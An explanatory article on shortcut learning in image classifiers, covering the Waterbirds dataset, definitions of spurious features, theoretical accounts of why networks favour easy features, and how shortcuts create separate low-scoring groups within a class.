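# Shortcut learning in classifiers: how spurious features produce outlier groups, and how to trace the cause

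## What a shortcut is and how it differs from a sound feature

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model learns to base its decisions on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in its training examples. The model then does well when the two still go together but badly when they don't. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) collects cases from medical diagnosis, text analysis and sheet-metal manufacturing. In the manufacturing case, a model predicted product quality from the speed of production instead of the forces applied. Shortcut learning is easiest to study in classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the research uses datasets in which researchers planted the misleading feature themselves.

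### The Waterbirds dataset

The best known of these datasets is Waterbirds, in which the task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built it from two existing photograph collections for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut each bird out of its original picture and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled waterbirds, and all other birds are labelled landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

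Each combination of class and background forms a group, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. An image is aligned if its background points to the right class and conflicting otherwise. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained a standard image network on the dataset and measured its accuracy in each group. The table shows those results, which come from a single run, alongside the group sizes from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

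| Group | Type | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 2,255 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 642 | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 642 | 93.6% |

Within each class only the background changes from one group to the other, yet accuracy falls by 22 points for landbirds and by 36 for waterbirds. The network relies heavily on the background, but it has evidently learned something about birds too, since a rule that used the background alone would get every image whose background conflicts with its class wrong.

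The network's average accuracy depends on the mix of test images. The Waterbirds test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, and the network classifies 85.8% of its images correctly. Weighting the same four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set gives an average of 97.0%. Sagawa and colleagues also weight by training share, and their own network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy has become the usual measure of the damage. Errors on waterbirds on land barely lower the weighted average because such images are rare. Among a thousand images drawn in the training proportions, about twelve would be waterbirds on land, and the network would misclassify five of them.

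### Scores, training and testing

An image network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list in an inner layer is the network's embedding of the image. From the last embedding the network computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its decision. With two classes a single score *s* is enough, positive for waterbird and negative for landbird. If *y* is +1 for a true waterbird and −1 for a true landbird, the margin is *y* × *s*. The margin is positive when the decision is correct, and larger the further the image is from being misclassified. Margins and embeddings preserve differences between images that the decision alone does not. For example, two landbirds may both be classified correctly even though the one on the lake has a margin barely above zero.

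Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the margin is negative and close to zero when it is comfortably positive. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, reduces the average loss over all training examples. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, set this average beside the quantity that one would want to be small:

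average loss = sum over groups of (share of the group × mean loss in the group)

worst-group loss = the largest mean loss in any group

In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. Landbirds on land are 62 times as common, so reducing their mean loss by a given amount lowers the overall average 62 times as much as the same reduction for waterbirds on land. A rule based on the background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The training objective penalizes this rule only on the other 240 images, and networks tend to favour whichever feature is easier to learn.

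Developers check a trained model on held-out test data, which are examples kept out of training. This check catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but it misses a shortcut if the test data come from the same source, because they contain the same misleading association. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis (2020), in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern but failed on pictures that broke it, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Location and shape each predicted the label perfectly in the training data, so nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule a human would have chosen.

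Shortcuts can also go unnoticed when developers choose between models. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the validation data used to compare models often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that depends on them keeps scoring well until someone uses it elsewhere. A test can expose the shortcut by pairing the spurious feature with a different class from the one it accompanied in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robot controllers that take instructions in language, pairs each instruction with a visual cue that went with a different task in training, and counts how often the robot attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one. This distinguishes errors caused by following the cue from other failures. The distinction is harder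 to make with only two classes, because any error on an example where the cue and label conflict will match the cue. One then has to compare the error rate on those examples with the rate on examples where the cue and label agree.

### Core and spurious features

A definition precise enough to argue with comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split the input into two parts, a core feature and a spurious feature, and consider the label *y* under two distributions of data, one for training and one for deployment, meaning the setting where people will use the model. Written as probabilities, their two conditions are:

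in training: P(*y* | core, spurious) ≠ P(*y* | core)

in deployment: P(*y* | core, spurious) = P(*y* | core)

The training condition requires the spurious feature to carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, so that someone who already knew the core feature could guess the label better by also looking at the spurious one. The deployment condition requires the spurious feature to add no information about the label once the core feature is known. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on the spurious feature. Because the spurious feature is a property of the data, a dataset can contain one without a given model having learned a shortcut.

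Tanaka and colleagues applied the idea to models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the values they encounter, not their size, so size cannot affect which one does better. Few applications allow such certainty about which information is irrelevant. Stretching the values without changing their order therefore leaves the outcome the same but changes many of the features fed to the predictor. A predictor that used all the features explained 85% of the variation in outcomes on the original problems and 23% on the stretched ones. One that used only the features that stretching does not change explained 45% on both.

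Waterbirds doesn't fit the definition exactly. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats as canonical the case where the core feature is perfectly informative in training and the spurious feature is imperfectly informative. Waterbirds is such a case because a bird's species determines whether it is a waterbird. Once the species is known, the background adds no information about the label, so strictly speaking, the definition's training condition is not met. One repair is to define the core feature as whatever the pixels reveal about the bird. When the bird is small or half-hidden, those pixels leave some doubt about the label, and in the training set the background helps resolve it.

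The other way to fix the definition is to drop the conditioning and ask only whether the feature by itself predicts the label. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, but 85% of those with water backgrounds and under 2% of those with land backgrounds. In the balanced test set they make up 22% on either background, so the background doesn't help predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues define spurious correlation in roughly this way, as any correlation between the target and a feature that is not relevant to the intended solution. This looser definition covers the stars and moons example, where location and shape each predicted the label perfectly. But it requires a judgement about which features are relevant, because real waterbirds spend time on water and the background would still predict the label in a representative sample of nature. The conditional definition works better in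 that case because it depends on whether the background adds any information about the label when the bird is clearly visible.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has no unified formal definition, and propose one that measures a model's reliance on a shortcut by comparing pairs of images. For Waterbirds, the first error rate is the share of pairs with the same kind of bird on different backgrounds that the model puts in different classes. The second is the share of pairs with different kinds of bird on the same background that it puts in the same class. The "shortcut bias" is the mean of the two rates, which is 0 for a model that sorts perfectly by bird and 1 for a model that sorts perfectly by background. On Kumar's test results the rates are about 0.24 and 0.34, giving a bias of 0.29.

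The measure is useful for comparing models but too broad to diagnose a shortcut. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5 without using the background at all. Li and colleagues prove that, where a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut in their sense, so their definition cannot distinguish a shortcut from an ordinary mistake.

### Neighbouring faults

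Overfitting is the fault most easily mistaken for a shortcut. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of individual training examples, so it does worse on new examples from the same source, where a shortcut still works. Reducing overfitting did not improve the Waterbirds network's accuracy on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues first found that accuracy in this group was at least 99.9% in training but 60.0% in testing. They then applied a standard remedy for overfitting, a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stops a network from fitting every training example. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank, but worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average accuracy stayed high.

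The network probably classifies most images by a shared rule that uses the background, and memorises the exceptions one at a time. When it can memorise less, it applies the rule to more of the exceptions. In Kumar's experiment, blurring the training images changed the trained network's decision for about 70% of those where the bird and background conflict, but for only 7% of landbirds on land and 4% of waterbirds on water. This supports the explanation, because memorised decisions should be more sensitive to blurring if they depend on the details of a single image. However, the evidence comes from one run on one dataset.

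The 56 waterbirds on land have correct labels, so they are not label noise, which means that the recorded label is wrong. They look mislabelled to anyone who judges by the background. A data-cleaning routine that discards examples whose labels a model assigns a low probability could therefore remove the examples that show where the shortcut fails.

A classifier can perform worse in a new setting without relying on a shortcut, since changes such as noisier recordings or different cameras degrade all models to some extent. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns systems for detecting faked speech, distinguishes these general shifts in the data from shortcuts, which cause selective failures. To establish that a model uses a shortcut, an experimenter has to alter the suspected cue while preserving the information that the decision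 should rest on.

The word "confounder" is more confusing, because many machine-learning papers use it for the misleading feature itself. In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlated. Steinmann and colleagues apply this definition to the bird example. If a bird's build and abilities (the core feature) determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, then they are the confounder, and the background is only one of their effects. Some shortcuts involve no common cause. For example, a chest drain on the X-ray of a collapsed lung is a consequence of the condition that the model should detect.

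In statistics, "spurious" describes any correlation that is not causal, which differs from its use in machine learning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both, so the correlation between the tidal range and the brightness of the night is spurious in the statistical sense. It is also stable, so a model that predicted one from the other would keep working. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they surveyed, only 12 used causality to explain what made a correlation spurious.

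Shortcut learning and unfairness can occur together, but each can also occur alone. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, so the network both relied on a shortcut and treated people unequally. The shortcut in Waterbirds involves no unfairness to people. A lender's model might be unjust even if it relies on a trait that predicts repayment just as well in use as in training.

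### Snow behind a wolf

A popular illustration of shortcut learning is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 pictures, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background, regardless of the animal. The researchers made the classifier bad on purpose to see whether people would notice, so the example shows what a shortcut looks like but is not evidence of how often shortcuts arise on their own.

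Whether snow is a spurious feature depends on where the classifier is used and for what purpose. Suppose a ranger uses it on camera-trap pictures from a snowy northern forest where wolves live and huskies rarely appear. The animal is often distant or blurred, so snow adds real information about what it is. The deployment condition fails, and snow is sound evidence. In pictures from a sled-dog race, snow lies behind every animal and adds no information, so the same feature in the same trained model is spurious. Steinmann and colleagues observe that if the purpose were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction.

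They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds and water, from those created by how the data was collected, as when one photographer's signature happens to appear on all the waterbird pictures. Correlations created by data collection are unlikely to hold outside the dataset. Those that exist in the world may or may not hold, and the disputes are about these.

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as spurious. The owners standing beside a dog, for example, may be critical to identifying that particular dog. They cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on backgrounds alone correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained on the objects had got wrong. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) likewise reports that removing the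 natural background lowered image models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points, and that backgrounds with no object in them still yielded the right class 13.3% of the time. But relying on context goes wrong on rare scenes. Janouskova and colleagues show a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, where the background would suggest a snow leopard.

Bell and Wang argue that such cases show spuriousness usually depends on what a developer intends and is seldom a property of the data. In their survey, 126 papers faulted a correlation because it would not generalise, and 104 because it was irrelevant to the task. They complain that the papers concerned with generalisation rarely specified what the model should generalise to. This criticism is fair, because no correlation holds in every conceivable setting, and requiring complete generality would make them all spurious. Once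 someone names the place of use, however, whether snow still adds information there is a question of fact that data from that place can answer. The answer may also be a matter of degree. The deployment condition is strict and excludes features whose link with the label weakens or reverses but does not disappear, although a rule learned from the old link misleads in those cases too.

### Other names for the problem

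Several research communities discovered this problem independently and gave it different names. One of these, "Clever Hans behaviour", refers to a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions and solve arithmetic problems. Steinmann and colleagues recount that careful examination showed Hans was relying on his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and he could not answer when he could not see a face. Researchers who inspect the evidence behind individual decisions favour the term, and their stock example is a classifier that recognised horse photographs by a source tag in the corner.

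"Simplicity bias" refers to a suspected cause, which Ye and colleagues describe as networks' tendency to favor simpler patterns, such as a background, even when a more complex one predicts the label equally well. "Group robustness" refers to the goal of performing consistently across groups, which in practice means raising worst-group accuracy. The three terms overlap so much that one experiment on Waterbirds could appear under any of them, but Delzer and Bender complain that researchers still cite mostly within their own community.

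A model can do badly on a small group without using a shortcut, because the group is hard or has few examples. A model can also use a shortcut without there being a worst group to measure. If the spurious feature matches the label perfectly in training, as with the stars and moons, the conflicting groups are empty until someone makes or collects the missing examples.

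## Why training settles on the easier feature

Networks trained on Waterbirds rely heavily on the background, even though it mismatches the label in 5% of the training images and the kind of bird always matches it. A network that chose features only by how well they predict the label would ignore the background, so something else must also influence which features networks learn.

### Predictivity and availability

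*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training set, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Texture, for instance, is highly available to image classifiers, which tend to rely on it where people rely on shape. Texture works for most photographs but can fail on a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's.

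Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data so that they could independently vary how predictive and how available a feature was. Each example began as two numbers, one core and one shortcut. The core number's sign predicted the class correctly 90% of the time, and the shortcut's did so equally often or less. A fixed procedure then spread both numbers over an input of 100 values. Scaling up the shortcut's contribution to that input made the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

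Neither feature predicted the class perfectly, so even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature and right 85% of the time, shortcut bias grew as the researchers added layers.

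The same preference appeared in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour carried one of the two features. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. This may help explain why classifiers trained on Waterbirds rely on the background, which usually covers more of the picture than the bird does.

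Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that very wide two-layer networks have the bias if their units are ReLUs but not if they are linear. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones unchanged. The proof approximates training as fitting different patterns in the data at different speeds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the same approximation and identifies shortcuts with the patterns that training fits fastest.

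### The digit beside the photograph

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that availability alone can determine which feature a network uses. Many researchers had attributed networks' success on new data to simplicity bias, the preference for simple patterns. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes by that feature alone. Colour, for example, separates white swans from bears with roughly one straight piece and fails only on polar bears. Shape is more accurate but needs a more complicated boundary.

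Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset is a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked with a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other always pairs the digit 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. A network trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly.

To find out which half a trained network used, the researchers randomised one half so that it no longer carried information about the class. Randomising the digits reduced the accuracy of four standard image networks to chance. Randomising the photographs had essentially no effect, even on the networks' scores, so the networks had ignored a feature they could have learned almost perfectly.

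Both halves predicted the label in that experiment, so networks could ignore one of them without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues gave networks an easy feature that predicted the label with 95% accuracy using a single cut, alongside others that needed six cuts but were always right. Networks trained without the easy feature learned the others and reached 100% on test data. Networks trained with it scored about 95%, and fell to chance when the researchers randomised it. Their training accuracy was higher, between 98% and almost 100%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions without learning the rule that explained them. Trying many learning rates, batch sizes and weight penalties did not help.

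*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the MNIST-CIFAR result, with accuracy of about 48% when the digits were randomised and 99.9% when the photographs were randomised. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) showed that networks can learn to use the photographs if they are prevented from using the digits. He trained a small network, found the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices, and barred the next network from using them. He repeated this over many rounds, barring more directions each time.

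The first-round network relied entirely on the digits. Swapping them for the other class's digits produced errors on nearly 100% of examples, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors on more than 70% of examples. Neither ordinary training nor training with Muon, a recent optimiser that gives weaker features a larger share of each weight update, made the network rely this much on the photographs.

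A network's inner layers could still contain information about the photographs that the network doesn't use to decide. To check this, Yunis trained a simple classifier on those layers to tell cars from trucks. It was right 65% of the time on early-round networks and 69% on later ones. Both figures are above chance, but Yunis cautions that they are probably inflated because the added classifier was nearly as large as the network it was testing. They are weak evidence that the networks learned anything about the photographs from ordinary training.

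The result depends on the shortcut predicting the label perfectly. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) used a related dataset, in which the photographs determine the labels and the digits are spuriously correlated with the labels, and found that standard training learned both features. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) varied the strength of a shortcut added to CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on clean images. Accuracy was 78.2% when the correlation between shortcut and label was 0.5, 58.5% when it was 0.95, and 10.2%, chance level for ten classes, when it was perfect.

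### Shortcuts when the core feature is easy too

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also use shortcuts when the core feature is simple. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks that should be easy, because the core feature always determines the label and separates the classes with a single straight cut, while the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. In one task, a linear classifier had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each input included an extra number representing background colour. Strengthening the link between colour and class in the training data lowered accuracy on test data where the link was reversed.

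Classifiers' reliance on spurious features is puzzling because the simplest example gives no reason for it. Suppose the core and spurious features are each +1 or −1. The core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature equals it 95% of the time. The four possible combinations form a square, and the line that leaves the widest gap between the classes runs through the middle and depends only on the core feature. Standard training of a linear classifier eventually approaches this line. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two properties of the data, which they call skews, that explain why real classifiers use the spurious feature anyway.

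The statistical skew concerns how long training takes. In the example, the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the two features, and both weights start at zero. At first every example has an equally strong effect on the weights. Because 95% of the examples are aligned and the rest conflict, the spurious weight grows 0.9 times as fast as the core weight. It settles at about 1.5, where the remaining effects of the aligned and conflicting examples balance. The core weight keeps growing, but each further increase of 2.3 takes ten times as many steps as the one before. The spurious feature's relative influence therefore fades extremely slowly, and training normally stops long before it is gone.

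The same example separates the effects of availability and predictivity. If the spurious number is three times as large, its contribution to the score initially grows about eight times as fast as the core feature's, so the classifier at first misclassifies the conflicting examples. But the contribution eventually settles at the same 1.5, because that level depends only on the feature's predictivity, meaning how often it is right.

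The geometric skew concerns the size of the weights and persists however long training runs. Images of birds or digits vary, so separating more of them by their core features takes larger weights. Training favours the solution that achieves a given margin with the smallest weights. A modest weight on the background separates all the aligned examples, so the core features need to separate only the conflicting ones. In Waterbirds that would be 240 images instead of 4,795. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the linear classifiers they studied do not rely on the spurious feature in easy tasks with neither skew.

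### A proof for networks that learn XOR

Linear classifiers cannot show how one feature interferes with the learning of a more complex one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed this interference through the whole training of a two-layer ReLU network. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1, and only three of them matter:

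label = −(first number × second number)

third number = label, with probability 1 − λ

The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which the network can use directly. λ is the fraction of examples in which the shortcut conflicts with the label, so a small λ means a strong shortcut. In Waterbirds, λ would be 0.05. All the other numbers are noise. Each training step uses a fresh batch of examples, which rules out memorisation as an explanation.

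In the first phase, all the weights are small and the margins are close to zero, so every example has roughly equal influence on the weights. Most examples are aligned. After a brief period in which each unit's weights line up, the shortcut's weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but they start far behind because the direct push each unit gets towards the shortcut from the first step is larger than the push towards XOR by a factor of about the square root of *d*. With 10,000 inputs, that factor is 100, ignoring logarithmic terms. By the end of this phase, the network classifies examples using only the third number.

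The second phase takes up most of the training. The network now gives aligned examples a margin of about +γ and conflicting ones a margin of about −γ. The force with which an example pulls on the weights depends on its margin:

pull of an example = 1 / (1 + e^margin)

At γ = 3, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output has magnitude 0.05 for an aligned example and 0.95 for a conflicting one. Aligned examples also contain the XOR pattern and make up nearly all of the data, but the shortcut already classifies them by a wide margin, so they now barely change the weights. Each conflicting example still has a large effect, but there are too few of them to compensate.

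The large shortcut weights also obstruct XOR learning by making the updates to a unit's XOR weights cancel. Reversing the signs of the first two numbers leaves the label unchanged, so every input has a mirror image with the same label that pushes those weights in the opposite direction. The two pushes cancel unless the unit is on for one input and off for the other. That rarely happens once the third number dominates, because it decides whether the unit is on and is the same in both inputs. XOR learning therefore slows exponentially as the shortcut grows.

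LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority (the aligned examples) and to 0 on the minority (the conflicting ones). This happens even though the network has by then trained on about as much data as it would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem requires the conflicting examples to become vanishingly rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log *d*. The reason lies in the balance of pulls on the shortcut's weights:

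net push on the shortcut = (1 − λ) / (1 + e^γ) − λ / (1 + e^−γ)

The first term comes from aligned examples and the second from conflicting ones. The push is positive at first and reaches zero when γ equals ln((1 − λ)/λ), or about 2.9 for λ = 0.05. If λ is small enough, γ never reaches this value during the period the theorem covers, and the shortcut keeps growing. If λ stays constant, γ eventually overshoots this value and the shortcut begins to shrink, which gives the network a chance to learn XOR.

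The evidence for constant λ is preliminary. In simulations with 100 inputs and a sufficiently large λ, several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some units specialised in XOR while others kept responding to the third number, so the network retained the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). If that weight starts at 0.01, XOR overtakes the shortcut after a training time of about 18 for λ = 0.05 and about 400 for λ = 0.001.

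Waterbirds, where networks still get many of the conflicting images right, resembles the constant case more than the one the theorem covers.

### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference without following individual training steps. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. Such a description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed wherever the rule predicts poorly:

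total cost = length of the rule + *N* × excess bits per example

Here *N* is the number of training examples. The excess is the average number of extra bits needed to record a label using this rule instead of the true probabilities. If the label is certain, a rule that is right 95% of the time has an excess of about 0.29 bits.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.3 bits per example, while a sound rule takes 1,000 bits and has no excess. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut takes 400 bits in total and the sound rule 1,000, so the shortcut is the better description. With 10,000 examples, the shortcut takes 3,100 bits and the sound rule still takes 1,000. The totals are equal when 0.3 × *N* = 900, which is at *N* = 3,000 examples. Above that number, the sound rule is the better description, and its advantage grows with more data.

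More data can also do harm if the sound rule is not the most predictive one available. Suppose a third rule takes 5,000 bits because it also memorises the quirks of each hospital that supplied X-rays, and that this saves 0.1 bits per example compared with the sound rule. The sound rule then needs the fewest bits in total only between 3,000 and 40,000 examples. Beyond that, the network adopts the third rule, which may fail at a new hospital. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect against unreliable cues.

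They tested both cases on a version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of digits in which colour is a spurious feature. The task is to decide whether a digit is below 5. In the first test, the digit always predicted the correct label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on the digit.

In the second test, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Colour alone did not predict the label, because it indicated opposite classes in two equally common environments. But each image also carried one of 100 watermarks, 50 for each environment, so a network that had memorised which watermarks belonged to which environment could combine watermark and colour to get every label right. As the training set grew, networks relied more on the digit at first, then less as they began to use the watermarks.

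Marty and colleagues then varied how noisy and how complex the features were and compared the predicted switching points with the observed ones. The correlation was 0.976, but they did not derive the predictions from first principles. To estimate the length of a rule, they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the excess error that accumulated before the networks learned it. "Simple" therefore means "learnable from few examples by this kind of network". The test shows that how quickly networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they will use when both are present, though it covers only small networks and toy images.

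### Where the accounts agree and differ

In these accounts, a shortcut lasts longer the less often it fails, and the estimated delays are similar. In the XOR unit, reducing the share of conflicting examples from 5% to 0.1% delays the switch by a factor of about 22. In the compression example, the same change reduces the shortcut's excess from 0.29 to 0.011 bits and delays the switch by a factor of about 25. The first delay is measured in training time and the second in number of examples, and both calculations are idealised. But they start from different premises, so their agreement suggests that the rarity of counterexamples matters more than the details of either model. Both also imply that training will never replace a shortcut that never fails, as in the MNIST-CIFAR experiments.

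Explanations of shortcut learning differ on what makes a feature easy. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes, Hermann and colleagues consider how strongly the feature appears in the input, and Marty and colleagues measure how many examples a network needs to learn it. A photograph's background may be easy in all three senses, so the three can rarely be told apart on real datasets. Nagarajan and colleagues' results count against Shah and colleagues' measure as a general explanation, because their classifiers used a shortcut even though a single straight boundary could separate the classes by the core feature. Marty and colleagues' compression account can fit this case, because varied digits take many examples to learn even when a straight boundary separates them.

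Only the compression account predicts that more data can make a network less reliable. The XOR model does not contradict this, since its core feature is perfect and no more complicated rule could improve on it. The accounts make different predictions about Shah and colleagues' second experiment, where networks chose a 95% feature over perfect ones. If the compression account is right, those networks should switch to a perfect feature once the training set is large enough that the bits saved by predicting labels better exceed the extra bits needed to describe the harder rule. An explanation based on training dynamics does not guarantee a switch, because the gradient may be too weak for a network to learn the harder rule even when it has enough data.

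The training procedure matters more than the compression account suggests. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) found that an idealised form of Muon learns strong and weak features in parallel when each step uses the whole training set. With small batches, it learned stronger features first, as usual. Penalising large weights also has inconsistent effects. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that, given enough examples, linear regression without a penalty learns on average no reliance on the spurious feature. Adding a penalty creates some reliance, which is still rising with the penalty at the value that gives the best test performance. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, by contrast, a moderate penalty helped networks move away from the shortcut, while a weak one left them relying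 on it and a strong one hindered learning altogether.

The accounts disagree most clearly about what happens after a network learns the core feature. In the idealised compression account, the network replaces one rule with the other. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their real networks switched gradually and may have used both features near the switching point. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks kept the shortcut even after learning XOR. Such a network can classify a conflicting example correctly but with a smaller margin than an aligned example, because the retained shortcut counts against the right answer.

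## How a shortcut splits one class into separate groups of outputs

A shortcut shifts the outputs of all the conflicting examples in a class by roughly the same amount, because they share a feature and the network applies the same weights to it. Their outputs therefore form a group separate from the rest of the class, even if no one has labeled the shared feature. Blur or an unusual pose can also lower an image's margin, but these affect each image differently, so the low margins are scattered through the class.

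### The size of the shift

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, calculated this shift for a two-layer network in the first steps of training. They treat every input as a sum of three vectors:

input = core feature + spurious feature + noise

Each class has its own core feature that appears in all its examples. The spurious features, such as water and land backgrounds, occur in both classes. The noise is random and differs between examples. Labels are +1 and −1, and the network initially gives every input a score of exactly zero.

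At first, such a network behaves almost like a linear classifier, so its score is close to the sum of what the three parts contribute. Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the contributions of the two features. Leaving out small error terms, they are, for an example in the positive class:

core contribution = *r* × *t* × (size of core feature)² × (examples in the class) / (all examples)

spurious contribution = *r* × *t* × (size of spurious feature)² × (examples with it in the class − examples with it in the other class) / (all examples)

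Here *t* is the number of training steps and *r* is a constant, the same in both lines. The size of a feature counts twice because a larger feature causes larger weight updates, and the resulting weights then multiply that feature. The subtraction arises because examples from the two classes push the weights in opposite directions. A background equally common in both classes therefore contributes nothing, no matter how much of the picture it fills.

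### Two humps in one class

Suppose each of two classes has 500 examples, 475 aligned and 25 conflicting. Each spurious feature has a squared size of 4, and each core feature has a squared size of 1. If the common factor *r* × *t* is 1, the core feature contributes 1 × 500/1,000 = 0.5, and the spurious feature contributes 4 × (475 − 25)/1,000 = 1.8 towards the class it usually accompanies.

| Class | Type | Examples | Core | Spurious | Score |
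|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | aligned | 475 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| Positive | conflicting | 25 | +0.5 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Negative | conflicting | 25 | −0.5 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Negative | aligned | 475 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −2.3 |

All 50 conflicting examples have scores on the wrong side of zero, although the core feature identifies the class every time. The groups are easiest to see one class at a time, because in a histogram of all the scores, the conflicting negative examples at 1.3 would appear next to the aligned positive ones at 2.3.

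Noise spreads each of these four values into a hump. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, each hump has a standard deviation of about 0.73, because the weights magnify the noise by a factor of 1.46. The positive class has a large hump centred on 2.3 and a small one, a nineteenth as tall, centred on −1.3. The centres are almost five standard deviations apart, so a cut halfway between them would put about three of the 475 aligned examples on the wrong side, and probably none of the 25 conflicting ones.

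Doubling the noise doesn't move the centres, but it merges the small hump into the tail of the large one. About 51 aligned examples and 22 conflicting ones would fall below the same cut, so most of the low-scoring examples would be aligned. In this example, the second hump disappears once the standard deviation of the scores exceeds about 1. A shortcut can therefore shift a whole group without leaving a visible gap.

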